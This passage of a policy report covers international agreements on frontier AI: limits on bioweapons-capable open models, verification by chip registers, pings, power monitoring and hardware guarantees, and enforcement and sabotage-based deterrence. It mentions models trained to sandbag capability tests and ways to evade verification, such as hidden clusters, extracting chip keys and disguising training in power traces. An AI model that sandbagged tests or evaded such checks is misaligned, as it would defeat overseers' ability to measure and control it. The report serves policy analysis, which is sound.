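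These models are improving quickly. *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (Pappas, August 2026) reported that research on AI-designed viruses was outpacing regulation. The new viruses infect only bacteria. A state can train such a model itself, so a rule has a better chance of controlling the physical steps that follow, especially orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA already screen many orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers showed that AI-designed variants could get past most of these checks, then helped fix the gap, so the screening standard would need regular updates.

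### Why a list of states needs every frontier developer

The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, which a list does not prevent. Once a company anywhere publishes a model above the threshold, every listed state can download it the same day. Suppose ten companies can make such a model and eight never publish one. If the other two each have an independent 30% chance of publishing one in a given year, the chance that the list fails that year is 51% (1 − 0.7²).

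Open models are also close behind the frontier. The British finding was a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on a broad set of tests. Neither figure is specific to biology, but if the lag there is similar, a rule will delay access by no more than a few months unless it binds open-weight developers before their models reach the threshold.

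Those developers could perhaps keep publishing if they could remove the dangerous knowledge. The most recent evidence from a leading model concerns cyberattacks rather than biology. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the skill apparently came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove.

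Filtering may work better in biology, which relies more on specific facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much longer than other safeguards did. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a state programme has plenty of documents to supply. An agreement could make filtering a condition of publication, but it would still have to require tests of the finished model.

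A rule with very few targets therefore has to restrict a great many developers, including American companies such as Reflection AI and, above all, the Chinese companies that publish the best open models. The range of companies it restricts is closer to that of a global agreement than the short list of targets suggests. The restrictions would be mild for most companies, but they could amount to a ban on the main product of a company whose business depends on publishing its best general model, since biological skill tends to improve along with a model's other abilities.

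This is also the best reason to leave China off the list. A rule that named China would require Moonshot and Alibaba to keep their own models from their own government, which no Chinese company could do. As a founding member, China could instead require its developers to test and filter models before publishing them. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that both countries have an interest in this because the danger from open models is not confined to any one state. The drawback is that China would keep full access even though the United States questions its own compliance, which some members of the US Congress would find hard to accept.

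### What existing agreements already cover

Four existing instruments each contain something a drafter could use.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Nearly every state | Making biological weapons, or helping anyone else to | No inspections |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | Helping non-state groups get weapons of mass destruction | Leaves out states' own programmes |
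| Australia Group (1985) | More than 40 countries, without China or Russia | Unlicensed exports of listed pathogens, equipment and know-how | Exempts published information |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 countries, with Russia but not China | Exports of missiles and their parts | Covers only delivery systems |

A government that knowingly gave another state a model to help it make biological weapons would already be violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is much less clear about a company that publishes a model for everyone without that purpose. Goldsmith adds that the convention is underfunded and that past violations have gone unpunished.

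Resolution 1540 is more demanding in that it obliges every state to maintain export controls on materials and technology related to these weapons. A government could reasonably decide that such technology includes the weights of a bioweapons-capable model. The resolution would then support a rule against supplying the weights to terrorists, but not one against supplying them to a foreign ministry of defence.

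The Australia Group is the quickest regime to adapt because it works through informal common lists, as COCOM did, so its members could add the weights of covered models without a new treaty. When one member refuses an export, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. AI companies need a similar practice for customers that one of them has banned. But the group's exemption for published information would cover open weights, which are the main problem. The leading publishers of open weights are also in a country outside the group.

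### Whether an agreement is premature

James Lewis, a technology policy expert at CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that calls for an international agreement are premature. In his view, countries agree to control weapons when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He saw little sign that China or Russia wanted serious talks about AI. He also suspected that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States, as it used to propose limits on conventional weapons that covered American arms but not its own. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about a rule on open weights, because it would restrict their companies more than most American ones.

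Lewis doubts that AI has changed the danger much. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but still unpredictable and hard to use. He overstates how rarely anyone has used them, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Most governments have nevertheless found these weapons unattractive, but that is less reassuring when a group wants mass death and doesn't care whom it infects.

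Lewis's most practical objection is that nobody understands AI well enough to write a lasting threshold like the one for missiles. The uplift studies largely support him. Competent researchers have reached different results within a few months of each other, and the best laboratory trial tested models that are now out of date. Lewis would rather amend existing nonproliferation agreements, but an amendment to the Australia Group's list would also have to specify which models it covers.

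A month later Nathan Paxton reached the opposite conclusion about timing. In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, he urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons immediately if the companies' reports of misuse were correct. His reasoning depends more on how governments see one another than on what the models can do. Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a country's research is defensive. If the United States locks China out of the most powerful AI, Chinese leaders may start to suspect American intentions in biology as well, and a programme they began as a precaution would look to Washington like a threat. This is another reason for a drafter to include China as a member.

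The United States and China have agreed since August to talk about AI, which weakens one of Lewis's points. Other parts of his argument favour a narrow rule over the alternatives. He thinks each additional participant makes an agreement harder to reach, and only a handful of governments have developers near the threshold. He is also right that these governments can't yet write a permanent definition, but they could start with a provisional one and revise it every six months, roughly the time open models take to catch up.

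Some steps don't need a definition. Companies in both countries could warn one another about customers they have banned for suspicious biological work, and governments could agree on common standards for screening DNA orders, which Goldsmith also recommends in a broader form. According to ScholarPeer, RAND found that several of its proposed defences weaken if the United States acts alone and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. If dangerous open models arrive sooner, governments that wait for a lasting threshold would have neither an agreement nor the defences.

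## Checking compliance under each design

Each design requires proof of something different. Under a ban on superintelligence, the parties have to know that nobody anywhere is carrying out a large training run. A coalition of democracies has to know that its chips and model weights have not reached outsiders. Under a bioweapons rule, governments have to know that developers test certain models, guard their weights and withhold them from the listed states.

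Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four checks:

- Developers did the computing they reported, and not something else.
- The reported models, data and code obey the rules.
- Known data centres do no large-scale work that they have not reported.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips, to break the rules on a large scale.

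A cheater will try to evade the check least likely to catch them, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. A ban needs all four checks. A coalition mainly needs to know where the chips are and who uses them, while a bioweapons rule depends mostly on checking whether the reported models comply.

### Why an absence is harder to prove than a shipment

Inspectors tracing a shipment start with a known object. A chip has a serial number, a seller and a buyer, and if it is missing at an inspection, the buyer has to explain why. To show that no large training run is happening anywhere, inspectors instead have to account for every chip that could take part in one, including undeclared chips.

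*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how many AI chips can be traced using public information. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but around a million of the rest. Even for chips with a known owner, it is often unclear which building houses them.

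Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

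The sites that satellites miss can hold enough chips to break a strict ban. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. They would take 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A higher ceiling is therefore much easier to verify, but it also lets everyone train models with a thousand times as much compute.

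Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as ceilings fall, searching for hidden sites will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does. But if the tracking works, the search only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins. After that, no new chips can reach a hidden site, and the ones already there gradually become obsolete.

### Why a capability is harder to see than a data centre

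Inspectors can look for a data centre's building, power supply and large output of waste heat, but a model is a file of numbers, and somebody has to test it to find out whether it can help make a virus. Its size and training compute are not enough to tell, because two models that match on both can differ greatly in what they know about virology.

The developer may also want the test to fail, and could train the model to underperform on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes designing tests that still work after such training as a very difficult open problem. Inspectors could look for signs of the training in the developer's records, but that is hard to do without exposing the developer's secrets.

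This problem is worse at small scale. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would intrude on ordinary computer users. That limit suits a rule on frontier training, but it excludes running a copy of a dangerous model, which can be done with a few dozen chips.

### Following the chips

A register of AI chips would begin with a census based on manufacturers' sales records and owners' declarations. Inspectors at the factories would then enter every new chip, and each company that tested, packaged, shipped or installed it would update the entry. Owners would report sales and send broken chips to an agreed site for destruction. Inspectors would regularly pick entries at random and ask to see the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie,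 2025) also proposes registering data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, so that nobody could build an unrecorded production line.

Governments also want to know where chips are between visits. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and satellite positioning. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, only inspector visits and pings met CSET's standards for accuracy and security. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply.

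A ping can show how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. In fibre-optic cable, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. The method can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. It also depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

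CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The American chip industry disagrees about whether pings are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips, but they put nothing in writing.

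The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the government choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. A drafter of an international agreement should write this requirement into the text, since many governments will prefer visits they can plan for.

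A register shows who has a chip but not what it is used for or who is renting it, so a coalition also needs access to cloud companies' customer records.

### Checking what a data centre does

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe them counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. For undeclared sites, there is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no state has ever used this right. It may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how a powerful government would respond to a demand.

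Once inspectors have counted the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing. One method is to repeat a sample of the declared work:

1. During training, the developer saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the weights. It gives inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
2. Inspectors later pick a stretch of training at random.
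3. A separate computer starts from the snapshot at the beginning of that stretch, repeats the work, and compares the result with the next snapshot.
4. Inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the data centre's chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a large secret run.

The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences, because large clusters do not always produce the same result twice. Finding a computer for the third step is harder. Neither American nor Chinese companies will send their best models to a data centre in the other country. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides have physically secured, which would take in secret data but output only a verdict. No one has built such a cluster that the United States and China both trust.

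*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to check that an operator has declared all the work done in a data centre. Inspectors would record a hash and the time of everything that entered or left the data centre. The operator would have to show, on request, that its declared work matched this traffic. The 2026 paper excludes undeclared sites from its scope.

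Inspectors can also attach power meters to existing buildings. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise they tried, they detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. All the power readings were simulated, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

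Recognising a training run is easier than measuring it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden work a machine could be doing, but the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's questions and answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code, which makes this one of the easier proposals for a suspicious government to accept.

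### How many devices to examine

Inspectors cannot examine every chip closely, so they have to rely on samples. Suppose they examine each device with probability p, and n devices are compromised. The formula for the risk from several holders of a dangerous model then also gives the chance of catching at least one device:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand new security devices. If 1,000 devices are compromised, this gives a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). If 3,000 are compromised, the chance is 95%. In a footnote, they mislabel the formula as the probability of catching none, but their 63% figure is correct.

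The same sample would probably miss a small violation. If somebody compromises thirty chips, about enough to run a copy of a stolen model, inspectors have a 3% chance of noticing. For a single chip the chance is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to extract a powerful model from a protected system. Inspectors would have to examine about one chip in six to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of sixteen compromised chips, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone run unmonitored. Random sampling therefore suits a ban on large training runs, or a coalition worried about bulk smuggling, much better than a rule about bioweapons.

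The formula assumes that the sample is random and that an examination never misses a compromised device. If examiners recognised only half of them, the 63% would fall to 39%. Sampling also cannot detect devices that were never on the register.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret project needs staff, any of whom might report it. If each of 100 participants had an independent 2% chance of doing so, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. With ten participants, the chance would be only 18%. The 2% figure is just an illustration, and a government could lower the actual chance by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

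An agreement can make whistleblowing more likely by offering money and protection. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's whole family. Inspectors could interview researchers directly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows with staff at chemical plants.

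These methods matter most for the ban's restrictions on research, because research leaves few other traces. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Confirming that an idea works at full scale usually takes many more chips, so inspectors have a better chance of catching a project at that stage. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

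Interviews and whistleblowers will become less effective as AI does more of the research. A project that once needed a hundred engineers may need only ten, leaving fewer people who might talk. Scher points out that copies of an AI system are also much harder to find than human experts, though closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people.

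National intelligence agencies can work without the target's consent, which makes them a coalition's main source of information about its rivals. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected some of this work by forbidding the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other monitoring. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without revealing its sources and methods, so countries without large agencies would have to trust the accuser.

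### Security devices built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to build compliance checks into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. It could keep records and combine them with those of other chips to produce a signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. The statement would not reveal the model or the data. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

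Governments would have to decide which chips get these devices. Under targeted deployment, only chips of special concern would have them, such as those exported to a country suspected of smuggling. Under comprehensive deployment, every new AI chip for data centres would have one. A coalition could start with targeted deployment, but a ban needs comprehensive deployment because developers could otherwise move forbidden work to chips without the devices.

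They would also have to decide whether the devices only verify or also enforce. A verifying device lets the owner do anything but can prove what the owner did. Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner can stop providing proof, so the method relies on the threat of penalties. An enforcing device blocks forbidden work, even after somebody steals or smuggles the chip. It could block its own use in large training runs, or stop working when its licence expired.

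Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's computers. An importer might accept this from an ally, but China would probably not accept it from the United States. A fixed set of rules that binds every chip equally would be easier to agree on, and Aarne and Petrie would let governments update the rules together. They also expect each side to suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design. One remedy is to put two processors in every device, one made by each side, and lock the device if the processors disagree.

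Even a perfect device couldn't reliably recognise a bioweapons project. Aarne and Petrie explain that a computation usually isn't malicious in itself, because the same search for flaws in a computer system helps both its defenders and its attackers. A device might block some especially dangerous biological data, restrict a chip to approved models with their safeguards on, or encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips. The last of these would be the most useful for a bioweapons rule, but it cannot protect a model whose developer has published the weights.

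### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each could in principle carry out all four checks on its own, so a state that got past one layer would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work | Basic versions are common, but probably not secure against a determined state |
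| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange | Needs new hardware and analysis methods |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat some of the work | Needs trusted clusters and trials at real sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in return for protection or money | Ready now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready now |
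| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, satellites and intercepted messages | In use now |

If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. The three layers that are ready today are probably less independent, because they all depend heavily on how well a government can keep its own people quiet. The technical layers would help most against governments that do this well, but they still need years of work. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, though they estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

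Governments can compensate for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors can also confirm that a chip is switched off much more easily than they can confirm that it is doing something harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat cutting the power as the last resort whenever inspectors can't establish what a data centre is doing. A ban that took effect next year would probably have to shut down more legitimate computing than one that took effect after five years of research on verification.

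A coalition could act sooner on chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of export checks that the US government could introduce in about a year. Leaked weights are much harder to trace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so an inspector would not find anything missing. Members therefore have to check one another's security before a theft happens.

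For a bioweapons rule, testers must first confirm that the model they test is the one customers use. They can do this by comparing hashes of the two models' weights inside a secure part of the chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Matching hashes confirm the model's identity, but an uplift test with human volunteers in a laboratory still takes weeks. Auditors can then examine how the developer guards the weights and whom it has accepted as customers. They can also pose as buyers from a listed state to see whether the developer turns them away.

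Publishing a covered model is the worst violation of a bioweapons rule and also the easiest to detect, since anyone can download the model and test it. But by then it is too late to withhold the model, so verification has to happen before release. By contrast, a coalition that discovers a smuggling ring can still recover some of its position by cutting off the buyers.

| Design | What inspectors check | Access they need | Readiness | Main gap |
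|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | No training run anywhere passes the ceiling | Large data centres, chip factories and researchers in every state | Chip counts and interviews now; reliable checks on what chips compute need years | Small hidden clusters, and research that needs few chips |
| Coalition of democracies | Chips and weights stay with approved holders | Sales records, buyers' data centres, cloud customer records and developers' security | Inspections now; more export checks in about a year | Remote rental, copied weights and outsiders' own laboratories |
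| Bioweapons rule | Developers test covered models, guard them and withhold them from listed states | Models, security measures and customer records at every frontier developer | Audits and basic tests now; tests that resist cheating need years | Abilities that tests miss, and the harm from a single leaked copy |

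## Getting states to join, comply and stay

Whether a state signs an agreement, obeys it and remains in it depends on what the state gets in return and on what it expects the other members to do if it breaks the rules or leaves. Inspectors can establish that a state has cheated, but they can't make it join, comply or stay.

### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known attempt to persuade most of the world to forgo a weapon that a few states keep. It recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

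About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments found the bomb too expensive or relied on American protection.

Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, so the offer of peaceful technology can't be the main reason that most members joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More members benefit from their neighbours also giving up the bomb. A ban on superintelligence could offer the same benefit, but it would attract only governments that fear what others might build.

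The nuclear treaty has also caused lasting resentment, because the five powers kept their arsenals. India refused to join, and its officials called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed, to a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. India eventually got much of what members had received for their restraint, because in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their rule against nuclear trade with states that reject full inspections. If AI suppliers made similar exceptions for important holdouts, other states would have less reason to join.

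Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before the notice expired, and left in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Many members don't recognise the withdrawal as valid, but neither their objections nor UN sanctions stopped the nuclear programme. No other member had withdrawn by mid-2026.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and four nuclear-armed states are outside it. That is a fairly good record, partly because other states can deter those four from using their weapons. A ban on superintelligence with four states outside it would fail if any of them could build it. A coalition of democracies can work with many states outside it, as long as they remain behind in AI. A bioweapons rule can work without any state that has no frontier AI developer.

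Governments also notice what happens to states that disarm. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, abandoned his weapons programmes in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. A state that gives up advanced AI will therefore want more than a written assurance. It could ask its rivals to accept the same data centre inspections that it does.

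### What AI could offer in place of nuclear power

The MIRI draft's nearest equivalent to peaceful nuclear power is the supervised use of AI chips. Scher and colleagues compare this to the IAEA's inspections, which let a country operate reactors if the agency can confirm they are peaceful. A member could own and even manufacture chips if inspectors could confirm they weren't being used for forbidden training. Besides denying chips to outsiders, members could refuse to rent them computing power or sell them access to AI models. The incentive to join is partly a threat, because members could have chips "without a protective response from other states", which in this draft can mean sabotage or a military attack.

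Separating peaceful from dangerous use is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb typically needs around 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But a chip that runs a hospital's model today can be used in a training run tomorrow. Selling access to models over the internet is safer than selling chips, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier.

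The nuclear field has a precedent for making dependence more acceptable. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. Parties to an AI agreement could reserve computing capacity in several countries for members whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. This reserve would cost more to maintain than a store of uranium, because chips become obsolete within a few years.

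A ban can offer states less than a coalition can because it stops the production of better general-purpose models. Its members can still share existing models, specialised medical and scientific systems, and the revenue from them. A coalition can offer new members the best models available, but this is worth little to a government that would have to give up power to qualify.

### Why a listed state has no bargain to accept

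A high-risk state on a bioweapons list gets nothing for complying, because the list places no obligations on it. Other governments stop their companies from supplying it. The state has probably already promised not to make biological weapons by joining the convention that bans them, so another promise would add little. At best, it could be removed from the list, which would only restore the access that most countries already have.

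The members could pay a listed state to change its behaviour, but that would reward states for having a suspicious programme. The United States tried something similar in 1994, when it promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production. The deal collapsed within a decade, and each government blamed the other. Negotiators may still want to attempt such deals, but they would have to negotiate them separately from the list.

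The states that have to join are the suppliers, and they have something to exchange. An American company that turns away a suspicious customer loses less if its Chinese competitors must do the same. China would get a say over the list and keep its access to American models, while its companies would give up some of their freedom to publish. This bargain is plausible if the tests are equally strict for both countries' companies.

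### From lost access to force

When a state breaks an agreement, the others can respond with increasing severity. They can first cut off its access to chips, rented computing power and models. They can then restrict its trade, freeze its assets and refuse visas to its officials. After that, they can sabotage its AI projects and finally use military force.

The threat of losing access works well against a country that depends on foreign chips and still has access to lose. That describes most members of a ban or a coalition, but not the United States, and it describes China less each year. The threat adds no pressure on a state that a coalition or a list has already cut off. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also under heavy sanctions, so the members of a bioweapons rule have few peaceful ways to put more pressure on them.

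States that agree to a bioweapons rule also need ways to penalize one another for violations. If a company in one member state published a model the rule covers, the other members could bar the company from their markets and make its government pay for more DNA screening and vaccine research. Sabotage or force would achieve almost nothing by then, because copies of the model would already be in other countries. The penalties therefore have to be certain enough to deter the company from publishing.

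### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

Disputes under the MIRI draft begin with a request for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

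Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Any member may take them if there is credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

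Scher and colleagues note that most agreements leave such threats unstated. The researchers prefer to write the threats into the agreement because clear threats deter better and the text can then limit their abuse. They cite as precedents Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The legal basis for using force is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Members can agree not to object when one of them attacks another, but they can't waive a non-member's rights. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then started a larger weapons programme in secret, so force can also make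 the problem worse.

Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China can block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it broke the rules, or a finding that its attack on somebody else was unjustified. The procedure could work against a smaller country, but the two states most likely to build superintelligence would be restrained mainly by fear of each other. Excluding the accused state from the vote could improve this, but both governments might refuse to join on those terms.

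### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

The two powers might restrain each other even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that other states would therefore disable the rival's project before it finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

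They expect a state to begin with espionage and then turn to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training data. It could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and use missiles only if those failed. A developer would find it hard to hide from such spying and attacks. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and spies or hackers could still get in.

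Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a purely voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They would use that threat to encourage cooperation, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its data centres run only ordinary services. To keep an attack from becoming a war, they suggest that governments agree on the order of escalation and build large data centres far from cities.

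Critics doubt that the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. Rivals must be able to communicate that line and monitor it, and they must have both the means and the will to respond. The target's expected losses must exceed its gain, and it must care about those losses.

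The main problem is the red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, but companies automate research gradually, so there is no single moment when a rival has clear grounds to attack. An attack after automation is complete may also come too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

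Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier copy of a model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. If delay isn't enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world, its rival has to threaten wider attacks, which are much more likely to start a war. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that no threat short of nuclear weapons is credible.

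Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. To the objection that governments lack the foresight to act in time, they answer that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. This makes it more likely that somebody would react, but it doesn't show that the reaction would succeed.

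In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give the whole argument about a 25% chance of holding. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that an argument can be improbable even when each of its few steps is likely.

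Uncertainty also makes the arrangement dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments could each believe they would win a war, or one could attack hastily because it wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could give safety researchers more time, but probably not indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous projects easier. They point out that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war.

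This kind of deterrence can conflict with other measures in an agreement. Barnett and Scher think it can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of computer security. But a coalition and a bioweapons rule both depend on companies protecting their models from theft by foreign governments. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient.

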